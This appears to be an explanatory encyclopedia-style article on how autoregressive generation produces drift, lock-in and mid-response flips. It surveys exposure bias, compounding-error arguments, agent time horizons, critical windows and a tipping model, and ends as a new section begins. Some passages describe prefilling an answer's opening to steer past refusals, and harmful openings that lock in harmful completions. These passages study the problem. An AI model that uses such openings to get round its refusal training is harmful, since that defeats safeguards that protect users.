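# Self-reinforcing drift and mid-response flips in language model output

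## How a language model writes, and what drift, lock-in and flips are

A language model is a program that continues text. It writes an answer one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the user's request and everything the model has already written. An early mistake, refusal or agreement therefore becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer. Researchers have studied this feedback since the 2010s, under names such as exposure bias, error accumulation and self-conditioning. It is one possible explanation for long calculations that go wrong, outputs that repeat themselves endlessly, and answers that begin by refusing a request and end by fulfilling it. Self-reinforcing drift is the gradual form of this feedback. A mid-response flip is an abrupt change of course within a single answer.

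### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model family, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This is called autoregressive generation.

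Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and a few words about it. The numbers below are invented, and each word or punctuation mark counts as one token.

| Answer so far | Next token | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Canberra | 0.80 |
| Canberra | , | 0.60 |
| Canberra, | an | 0.50 |
| Canberra, an | inland | 0.40 |
| Canberra, an inland | city | 0.90 |
| Canberra, an inland city | . | 0.90 |

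At the first step, the model also gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.15 and "Melbourne" 0.05. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "Canberra". Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about 15% of runs would start with "Sydney".

Temperature, written T, controls how random the draw is. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 "Canberra" rises to 0.96 and "Sydney" falls to 0.03; at T = 2 they are at 0.59 and 0.26. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Greedy decoding makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't remove the feedback. If a wrong token is the most probable one, greedy decoding picks it every time and then builds on it.

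The probability of the whole answer is the product of the step probabilities, which is how Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, write it too. With x for the request and w₁ to wₙ for the tokens of the answer:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid x,\,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

For the Canberra answer this gives 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.08. The terms w₁ to wᵢ₋₁, to the right of the vertical bar, are the text the model has already written, called the prefix. The prefix is empty in the first factor, and from the second factor on it is an input alongside the user's words. If the first word were "Sydney", every later factor would change. "Harbour" might have a probability of 0.45 after "Sydney, a" and practically none after "Canberra, an". The model also cannot go back and alter w₁. A later sentence can correct the wrong city,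 but the wrong city stays in the prefix.

### Training on other people's text

Models learn these probabilities mostly from text that people wrote. In training, the model predicts the token that follows a human-written prefix, and the training procedure raises the probability of the token the human used. If the model's best guess was "Sydney" where the human wrote "Canberra", the next prediction still starts from "Canberra". This is called teacher forcing, and it means that the model never has to continue from its own mistakes during this training.

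During training, a language model predicts each token from human-written text, but during generation it has to continue from its own output. Exposure bias is the mismatch between the two, and the term is also used for the harm people attribute to that mismatch. Arora and colleagues describe the feared loop: a poor token makes the context unfamiliar, the model handles that context badly, and the next token takes the text further from anything a person would have written. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) criticizes writers for treating teacher forcing and exposure bias as the same thing, when the first is the cause "(if any)" and the second is the symptom.

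Researchers disagree about how much harm, if any, it does when a model continues its own text. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared continuations of human-written prefixes with continuations of model-written ones. The model-written prefixes caused some loss of quality, but the loss was limited and did not seem to grow along the text. But Arora and colleagues measured accumulating errors in GPT-2, a small model, and tied them to theorems about how quickly a learner's mistakes can compound.

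A model that has been through only this first stage is called a base model. It predicts text, and Anthropic describes it as not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers then train it further on chosen examples and on feedback from people who rank alternative answers. This later training includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Some of the later stages score answers the model itself generated, so current assistants get practice with their own prefixes. Findings about exposure bias in GPT-2-generation models may therefore not apply to them.

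Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, points out that this is ordinary token generation applied to solving a problem. The reasoning is therefore a long prefix to the answer. A wrong step in it can cause errors in everything that follows, but the extra length also leaves more room for a later step to correct the mistake.

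### Prefilling

Usually the model writes its answer from the first token. In prefilling, someone else writes the opening words and the model has to continue from them. In the formula, that person fixes the first few w's and the model computes the remaining factors as usual.

Several companies have let programmers supply the opening of a model's response as an ordinary feature. In Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour. The supplied opening says Claude doesn't have one but then leans towards green, so the model only has to add the reason. Supplying a single opening brace makes the model skip the pleasantries and produce data in the JSON format. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* (2025) gives its Qwen models the words "Spring has come, the earth" and gets back a sentence about the earth awakening.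 The Chinese developer DeepSeek has a test version that accepts supplied reasoning as well as a supplied opening, according to its *Chat Completions API*.

Anthropic stopped accepting prefilled answers with Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, and later models don't accept them either (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026). Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists steering around unnecessary refusals among developers' past uses of prefills, and recommends plain instructions instead. Safety researchers have used forced openings to test how far a refusal depends on its first few words. Programmers can still insert invented model messages earlier in a conversation. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also reject any temperature other than the default. Experimenters who need to fix the start of an answer or set the sampling randomness must therefore use older models, other providers' models, or models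 whose weights are free to download.

### Three patterns, and the same feedback at work in good answers

Drift is a gradual change in a model's output, reinforced by the text the model has already written. Suppose a user asks for a neutral description of a seaside town. The model calls the beach pleasant in its first sentence and the promenade delightful in its second. The praise grows only slightly from one sentence to the next, but by the eighth the model says the town has no equal in Europe.

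In lock-in, the prefix has made one outcome far more likely than it was at the start. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a model whether to keep accepting cheques, and of 100 fresh answers, 55 recommend it and 45 advise against it. When the model generates another 100 answers with "Yes" fixed as the opening word, 98 recommend it. If 98 of the first 100 had already said yes, the opening word would have had almost no effect, however confident the answer looked.

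A flip is an abrupt change of behaviour within one output. For example, a user asks for a birthday verse teasing a colleague about his baldness. The model declines because jokes about appearance can hurt, but two sentences later it writes "Still, here is one for the card", followed by four rhyming lines. A flip can also go from complying to refusing.

A reader can see a flip in the text, but lock-in may leave no visible sign. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the British head of state and first writes the current year. If it writes 2021, the answer becomes Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, King Charles. Either answer reads smoothly on its own, so only someone who generates the text many times can see that a single token determined it.

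Feedback keeps a text consistent, so it is not a defect in itself. Bigelow and colleagues also imagine a story in which Billy wakes up in either a hotel or a spaceship, and a reader would want the next page to keep the same setting. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and keeps it in mind. A chatbot in the same role need not have picked anything. It generates each yes or no to fit the answers already given, and the object emerges only at the end, so the consistency within any one game comes entirely from the prefix. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns this into a web game for classrooms, in which students can rewind the dialogue and sample again, and small differences lead to quite different outcomes.

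The partial solution a model continues from can lower or raise its accuracy on mathematics problems. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), a model solved 50.3% of its problems unaided, but only 38.3% when it had to continue from the first 30% of a wrong solution. Correct partial solutions raised accuracy. A model whose output didn't depend on its earlier text would avoid the harm from wrong steps but lose the benefit of correct ones. Models can also recover from errors in that text. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model sometimes repaired an error that the experimenters had planted in its reasoning, without being prompted to look for one.

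### Did the text cause the later error?

Suppose somebody collects a thousand long answers and finds that step six is wrong more often when step five is wrong. This doesn't show that the first error caused the second, because those questions may have been hard throughout.

Economists have faced this problem in studying unemployment. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, and *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two possible explanations. Under true state dependence, unemployment itself changes a person's prospects. Under spurious state dependence, people may have differed from the outset in ways nobody measured, and past unemployment is only a sign of who was already at risk. Heckman illustrates both with urns, where drawing a red ball represents unemployment. In the spurious case, each person has an urn with a different share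 of red balls and puts every ball back after drawing it. In the true case, all the urns start out the same, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn. In both cases, people who have drawn red are more likely to draw red again.

The two cases can match exactly. Suppose one model gets easy questions half the time, with a 5% chance of error at each step, and hard questions the other half, with a 40% chance. For any given question, the steps are independent, so earlier text doesn't affect later errors. Among answers with an error in the first step, 36% will also have one in the second, compared with 19% of the other answers. A second model finds all questions equally hard. It errs in the first step 22.5% of the time. An error there raises the chance of error in the second step to 36%, while a correct first step lowers it to 19%. Two-step records from these models would be indistinguishable,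 though only the second model has feedback.

Shared difficulty is a real concern. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. They used activations recorded before the model wrote its first token. For one small mathematics model under greedy decoding, the probe scored a solved problem higher than an unsolved one 84% of the time, compared with 61% for question length and 50% for guessing. Since the model had not yet written anything, its own text cannot have caused whatever the probe detected.

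In David's experiment, error rate would rise with output length even if no token had any effect on the next, because the hard problems needed longer reasoning and the model Qwen3-8B failed them more often. It solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. Only 566 of the 1,500 outputs were still running at token 512, and hard problems were over-represented among them.

Heckman's remedy was to follow the same person over time, and the equivalent for a language model is to compare runs on the same question. This controls for more than following a person does, because two sampled runs of one model on one prompt differ only in the tokens drawn. Any systematic difference in how the runs end must therefore come from their text. The early error may still not be the cause, since one run may have started with a clumsy method that produced both the early error and the later one.

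Three kinds of study try to get further:

- Editing the prefix changes the suspected text and keeps the task the same, as when Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a record of their earlier answers with a chosen share of errors in it.
- Resampling from the prefix means stopping at a given token and generating many fresh continuations, as Bigelow and colleagues did, so that a jump in the outcomes from one token to the next shows what that token contributed.
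- Reading internal activations can show how much of the outcome was predictable before a given piece of text existed, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares right and wrong answers to the same question so that difficulty cannot account for the prediction.

Activations alone are the weakest of these as evidence of cause, because a probe only finds a correlation. In one test in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a baseline of four features describing the question's difficulty, such as its length and number of premises, predicted success on new data better than every probe of the model's internal state. An edit does establish a cause, but it is somewhat artificial because the planted mistake may be one that the model would hardly ever have written.

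## Mathematical results on compounding errors and sudden commitment

### LeCun's argument that long answers fail

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that autoregressive language models are "doomed", because every token they write is another chance to go wrong. The argument is a short piece of algebra that LeCun posted online; a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "autoregressive LLMs always err"), copies out the posts. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

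$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. LeCun accepts that training can reduce e, but holds that only non-autoregressive models would remove the problem.

The same algebra shows how long a task a model can manage. Let p = 1 − e be the accuracy of each step and s the success rate somebody needs. The longest workable task has H steps, where p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

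$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Success after 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the 50% horizon ten times longer, although the gain looks small on a test of single steps. So even if LeCun's formula is right, the limit it sets on length depends on e.

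The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never corrects one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun has called independence a strong assumption, but the argument works with a weaker one. The chance of writing n tokens without an error is exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), where eᵢ is the chance of an error at token i if all earlier tokens are correct. This product shrinks exponentially if the error rates stay above some fixed positive level. But the rates may fall if correct text makes later tokens easier. For example, if the rate starts at 0.01 and halves every 100 tokens, the chance of an error-free answer levels off at 23%.

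The formula (1 − e)ⁿ includes no feedback. It counts an answer as wrong from its first error, so whether that error causes others makes no difference. The success rate would fall along the same curve if no error affected any later word. LeCun's argument is therefore that longer answers have more chances to fail, and a falling success rate on longer tasks is not evidence of self-reinforcing drift.

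Feedback starts to matter once errors can be repaired. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance r of getting back on track at each step. Miranda reports no results yet, but the algebra is easy to work through. The chance of being on track after n steps is

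$$\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

If e is 0.01 and r is 0.05, a 100-token answer ends on track 83% of the time, compared with LeCun's 37% with no recovery, and longer answers do almost as well. If r is only 0.001, the 83% drops to 39%. The dispute is therefore largely about r, especially whether a model's own mistakes make it less likely to recover, as experiments on self-conditioning suggest.

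Another rebuttal is that most tokens hardly matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide an answer into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and n − k others that the surrounding text makes easy to predict:

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate and the rest are safe, it comes out correct 82% of the time. Accuracy avoids exponential decay only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the length of the answer, n. Arbuzov and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis and have not fitted it to data. Some of their evidence counts against it. They cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and if k is always 9% of n, the decay is still exponential, but eleven times slower. *Information-Theoretic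 Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) also replaces the independence assumption, using a rate of degradation that depends on how strongly the output's tokens are correlated.

### A comparison with AI agents' time horizons

The best-known data on success and task length come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps by running commands and reading the results. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

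This rules out treating e as a fixed constant. Suppose an agent writes 500,000 tokens during a 27-hour task. To succeed half the time under LeCun's formula, it could average only one fatal error per 720,000 tokens or so. A rate that low is hard to believe unless agents repair most of their mistakes. METR's first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had already found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an older one, which tended to repeat the failed action.

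But long horizons don't show that the exponential shape is wrong, because the same shape with a smaller e would also produce them. It is better to test how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied LeCun's kind of formula to METR's data, with a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work rather than each token. Under this formula, an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged the fit about as good as that of METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter.

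Across models, METR's paper put the 80% horizon at four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would make it about three times shorter. Success rates therefore drop early and then fall more slowly than an exponential would. The natural reading is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, and Ord had come to accept this by 2026, according to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

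Zhao proves that the curve can't support this conclusion. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 240 minutes on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. Averaged over all the tasks, its 50% horizon would be 72 minutes and its 80% horizon 18.5 minutes, a factor of 3.9. This is Heckman's spurious state dependence again, because the long tasks the agent completes are mostly of the easier kind. In Zhao's analysis, any curve of METR's type whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could come entirely from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates.

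Repeated runs of the same task give more information. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task with the same failure rate, and the horizon for four successes out of four should be four times shorter than for one out of one. Zhao cites a reanalysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría that found it only about 2.3 times shorter. A gap that small would fit a failure rate that rises during a task, contrary to Ord's later view. It would also arise if human time were a poor guide to difficulty for AI. For example, if an agent always solved some one-hour tasks and never solved others, four runs would all succeed as often as one.

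There is good reason to doubt human task time as a unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 but barely changed the doubling time.

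Zhao suggests observing the same task at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes close to this, with 10,664 runs on families of tasks of adjustable length. Exponential decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, accuracy held up until some critical length and then fell. So LeCun's curve often describes agents on a controlled task fairly well.

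### Next-token prediction as imitation

Learning theorists study the problem as one of imitation learning, in which a program is trained to copy what an expert does in the same situations. For a language model, the situation is the request plus the prefix, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the text. Exposure bias has a counterpart in self-driving cars trained on recordings of a good human driver, because the recordings don't show how to get back onto the road from the verge.

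The traditional result was discouraging because it showed that losses can grow much faster than the number of steps. Suppose a learner has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and its first mistake spoils everything that follows. On average, it loses about 5 steps out of 100, but about 19 out of 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss because there are twice as many places to make a mistake and each mistake can spoil twice as many steps.

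Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this growth is avoidable. Their result needs a measure of how far a model's answers are from the expert's. Squared Hellinger distance does this for whole answers:

$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_{\text{answers } a}\left(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

Here P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities that the model and the expert give answer a. The result is 0 if they give every answer the same probability and 2 if they have no answer in common. For a yes-or-no question, if one answers yes 80% of the time and the other 50%, the result is about 0.10.

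Suppose teacher forcing on n texts picks the best-fitting model from a set Π of candidates. Suppose also that one candidate matches the human distribution exactly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where |Π| is the number of candidates. With a million candidates, 100,000 texts and δ = 0.01, the squared distance is at most 0.00037. On any quality score from 0 to 1, the model's answers would then average at most 0.02 below the human ones. The length of the texts appears nowhere in the bound.

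Every token carries some risk, but longer training texts also contain more tokens, so a candidate model that is slightly wrong at every token is easier to detect. In LeCun's terms, the per-token error rate e shrinks as the texts get longer. The guarantee only covers answers of the same length as the training texts, and it requires that the candidates use the same parameters at every position, as language models do, and that the score apply to the whole answer. If each token can earn or lose a point, the possible loss grows with length again.

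Foster and colleagues trained models to imitate a simulated walking robot and an Atari game player, and neither did worse on longer runs. Length also made little difference in their simplified tests of text generation with transformers, the type of network behind current language models, although they describe those results as more nuanced.

The condition that some candidate matches the target exactly is hard to meet. When none does, theorists call the problem misspecified. This is probably the case for a small model trained on the whole internet, or a weak model trained to copy a stronger one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the error can then grow with length again. In their construction, the best candidate has a squared distance of ε² from the target, but next-token training picks one whose squared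 distance is about ε² times the length H, up to a ceiling. If ε² is 0.0001 and the answers have 1,000 tokens, the trained model's squared distance can be roughly 0.1, ignoring a constant factor, which is a thousand times that of the best candidate.

Changing the training objective can only partly help. The approximation factor is how many times worse the trained model is than the best candidate. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any objective that sums a separate loss for each token, this factor must, in the worst case, grow at least in proportion to H. A different statistical method keeps the factor constant but requires far too much computation to be practical. For a simple class of models, they also show, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient method can do much better than a factor that grows with length.

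These results describe worst cases. Rohatgi and colleagues constructed problems on which next-token training amplifies errors, but nobody has shown that ordinary text is such a problem or measured how badly misspecified current models are. Both theorems concern imitation and do not cover the later stages of training. A model that met Foster and colleagues' bound perfectly would still reproduce human mistakes at the human rate.

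### A first step that training never teaches

Rohatgi and colleagues mention Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan alongside LeCun as people who suspect a fundamental limitation in next-token prediction. But Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) differs from LeCun's. They claim that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning the right first step.

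Their example is a star-shaped maze with, say, five arms leading out from a centre, each a chain of numbered points. The model sees a shuffled list of which points connect, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the route. It must work backwards from the goal to choose the right arm. During training, however, the prefix already contains the correct first point when the model predicts the second, so it can look up that connection and each one after it in the list. Once it has learned to do this well, the training signal contains almost nothing that teaches it to choose the right arm. When it has to write the route by itself, it guesses the first point, is right one time in five, and then follows the arm it picked to the end without error.

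In this idealised case, success is 20% whether the arms have 4 points or 40, so errors don't accumulate with length. The model makes its only mistake when it chooses the first token. Its own text can't be the cause, because it hasn't written any yet, though that token determines the rest of the answer. The example is compatible with Foster and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the candidate that fits the data best. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that ordinary training may not find that candidate, even for a network that can learn the task when the route is written backwards.

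### Critical windows

The star maze is a case of sudden commitment, and *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) offers a general theory of such cases. One of its examples is a demonstration by Anthropic in which Claude stopped coding to look at pictures of Yellowstone. The theory grew out of work in *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) on image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. In these models, features such as the subject of the picture emerge within narrow stretches of the process.

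Some commitment is unavoidable in any answer. Let q be the probability, given the prefix so far, that the finished answer will be yes. By the last token, q must be 0 or 1. If q starts at 0.5, the squares of its token-to-token changes add up to 0.25 on average. A single jump of 0.5 produces this total, but so do 100 changes of about 0.05 each. A theory of sudden change therefore has to explain why the changes are concentrated in a few tokens.

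Li and colleagues treat a model's possible outputs as a mixture of groups, such as right and wrong answers, or safe and harmful ones. They then cut a finished answer short and resample from there. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, filled in five blanks, starting with whether a pirate or a ninja jumped across the ship and whether a woman adopted a dog or a cat. If they cut an answer with a pirate and a dog just before the animal, the new answer keeps the pirate, because that word is still in the prefix, but the model chooses the animal again.

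Their main theorem generalises this. Call the answers with a pirate and a dog the small group, and all the answers with a pirate the large group. Total variation, or TV, is the biggest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that after the cut

- prefixes from the small group and the large group are almost indistinguishable, with a TV of at most ε
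- prefixes from the large group and from all other answers are almost completely distinct, with a TV of at least 1 − ε².

The regenerated answers then look like a sample from the large group, to within

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where W is the probability of being outside the large group divided by the probability of being inside it. For ε = 0.05 and a large group that makes up at least half of all answers, the limit is 0.085. A critical window is the stretch of text over which regenerated answers go from resembling the large group to resembling the small one. For the dog it is a single token.

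The theorem requires no assumption about what kind of text the model writes, and the bound doesn't get worse as answers get longer. But the theorem applies only if someone can specify the groups and some cut satisfies both conditions, and it doesn't determine where in an ordinary answer the window will fall. The window can also be long. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model solving a problem is in either a strong mode, where it takes a step forward with probability 0.5 + Δ, or a weak mode, where that probability is 0.5 − Δ. With ε = 0.01, their formula gives a window that ends about 495 steps in for Δ = 0.1 and about 124 steps in for Δ = 0.2, regardless of the solution's total length.

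The theory is more useful for harmful requests, where it predicts that the window lies in the first few tokens if refusals and harmful answers nearly always start with different words. Training on examples that start like harmful answers and then turn into refusals would make the two groups overlap, so a harmful opening would no longer determine whether the rest of the response is harmful.

On the fill-in test, the probability of getting the same answers again jumped exactly at the windows predicted by the theory. This was almost guaranteed, because Li and colleagues located each window by finding the first token that revealed the choice. Their reasoning test was less predictable. They took 400 questions from each of seven sets, cut the responses of three small open models at various fractions of their length, and sampled 100 new endings from each cut. They counted a critical window whenever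 the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 0.5 from one cut to the next. On competition mathematics, these windows appeared in 42.2% of responses from the Llama model, 30.2% from Phi-3 and 16.6% from Qwen-2.5.

Answers with a jump were also less accurate. The gap reached 73 percentage points for Llama on easy science questions but was only 3 points for Qwen on one set of algebra problems. Question difficulty could produce this pattern even if jumps don't cause errors. A model that gives the same answer nine times out of ten from a blank start has little room for a jump of 0.5. Jumps appear mostly on questions where the model was unsure to begin with, which it also tends to get wrong.

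### Johnson and Huo's tipping model

The critical-window theory doesn't depend on the model's internal workings, and it would apply equally to a library of human stories read one word at a time. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, instead propose a physical mechanism. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), they derive a formula for when acceptable output turns bad.

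Their model reduces a conversation to four kinds of content: the prompt A, good output B, bad output D and anything else, C. Each is a vector, a list of numbers. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results, so it is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. Attention, the part of a language model that draws on earlier text, becomes a weighted average of everything so far, and items with a larger dot product with the latest item get more weight. The next item is B or D, whichever has the larger dot product with that average.

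If the prompt is closer to D than to B, bad output comes at once. If it is closer to B, good output comes first, but it may not last. Where B·D is larger than B·B, each good sentence shifts the average a little further towards bad ones. The tip comes after n* good sentences, where

$$n^*=\frac{\sum_i (P_i\cdot B-P_i\cdot D)\,e^{P_i\cdot B/T}}{(B\cdot D-B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T}}$$

rounded up to a whole number. The Pᵢ are the items in the conversation so far and T is a constant set by the network's design. The top of the fraction is the head start that the conversation gives to good output, and the bottom is how much of it each good sentence uses up.

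Johnson and Huo illustrate this with A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and the conversation A, C, C, A. If C is (0.2, 0.2), which points towards D, the formula with T = 1 gives 0.14, so the output turns bad after one good sentence. If C is (−0.2, −0.2), it gives 3.3, so the output turns bad after four. How long the answer to the same question stays good can therefore depend on what came before it. This result is deterministic, whereas in the critical-window theory the outcome can depend on which token the model samples.

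The delayed tip, in which good text leads to bad text, requires B·D to exceed B·B. This is possible only if D is a longer vector than B, so the tip could never happen if all the vectors had the same length. Johnson and Huo keep the vectors' original lengths, and report that comparing directions alone gives differences ten to a hundred times smaller.

They tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, small by current standards, using three loaded questions such as whether the Earth is flat. They report that the formula was right in 16 of the 18 cases, while always predicting an immediate tip would have been right in 13. If the cases were independent, a method with the same success rate as that simple rule would get 16 or more right about 9% of the time by chance. Both failures involved negation. The vector for "The Earth is not flat" is close to the vector for "The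 Earth is flat".

In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) added a model with 12 billion parameters and got the timing right, immediate or delayed, in 19 of 21 cases. They also passed the vectors through one complete transformer layer with random weights 50 times. The tip came after 5.1 steps on average, rather than the simple model's 4, so the full layer delayed the tip but did not prevent it. Their journal article on the mechanism, *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), calls the picture "extremely simplified" and compares it to a paper plane.

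All seven of these language models are base models, with no training to refuse. Johnson and Huo argue that the mechanism carries over to commercial chatbots, and point to 207,443 chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people who had come to harm. A reply was more likely to be undesirable when a larger share of the earlier conversation was undesirable. Feedback would produce that pattern, but so would a user who kept raising the same dangerous subject. A direct test would need the chatbot's internal vectors, which outsiders can't get for ChatGPT-4o, Johnson and Huo's main commercial example.

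## Experiments that edit the model's earlier output

Researchers who control a model's input can test directly for the feedback that Johnson and Huo's chatbot records can't establish. They replace some of the model's earlier text and see whether that changes what it writes next.

### The dispute over exposure bias

He et al. trained a language model on about 50 million words of Wikipedia and had it continue four kinds of prefix: human text, the model's own text, human text with the words shuffled, and random words. If errors led to more errors, the model should have written clearly worse continuations of its own text than of human text. With prefixes about 100 words long, they saw no noticeable difference. Even after shuffled words, the model wrote fairly good sentences.

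He and colleagues then scored the 20 words that followed a human prefix and divided by the score after a model-written prefix, so a ratio above 1 means that the model did worse when continuing its own text. On BLEU, a score that counts short word sequences shared with human text, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for prefixes of 20 to 60 words. Shuffled prefixes gave 1.06 at 20 words and 1.10 at 60. Another test compared the model's next-word probabilities with the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for human text, so they used a large trained model in place of the human writer and trained a smaller one on its output. The smaller model's own prefixes raised its error by 0.1% to 2.7%, with no upward trend. If the model wrote for a while after a shuffled prefix, the harm was smaller, which they call self-recovery.

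Arora and colleagues measured the total error over a long text instead of the quality of a short continuation. At each step, they compared GPT-2's probabilities with those of a reference model, a copy of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia. The error is the average logarithm of the reference model's probability divided by GPT-2's. Let ε be the average error per token when GPT-2 reads human text, and R the total error over l tokens when it reads its own. If errors don't accumulate, R is lε. In the worst case from imitation learning, it is l²ε. The excess due to exposure bias is

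$$\text{excess}=\frac{R-l\varepsilon}{l\varepsilon}$$

GPT-2 continued 20,000 Wikipedia openings, up to a length of 512 tokens. The excess error, measured relative to the error expected without accumulation, rose roughly in a straight line with length, so the total error grew faster than the text did. The excess reached 61% with greedy decoding, 39% with sampling at temperature 1 and 25% at temperature 1.2. Arora and colleagues call the growth in total error near-quadratic, but a 61% excess is 1.6 times the error expected without accumulation, compared with 512 times in the worst case for 512 tokens.

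The two findings conflict less than their conclusions do. He et al. sampled at random and reported prefixes of up to 60 words, with similar results at 80 and 100. If the excess under random sampling also grew linearly to 39% at 512 tokens, it would be only about 5% at token 60. The scales also differ, because Arora et al. add up logarithms, which have no upper limit, so a few very improbable tokens can dominate their total, while BLEU has a fixed maximum. Arora et al.'s reference model was also trained on the Wikipedia collection and GPT-2 was not, so part of the measured error may be GPT-2 drifting away from Wikipedia's style. The results are compatible with a loss that is tiny over tens of words and noticeable over hundreds, at least in small base models.

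### A running sum with an edited history

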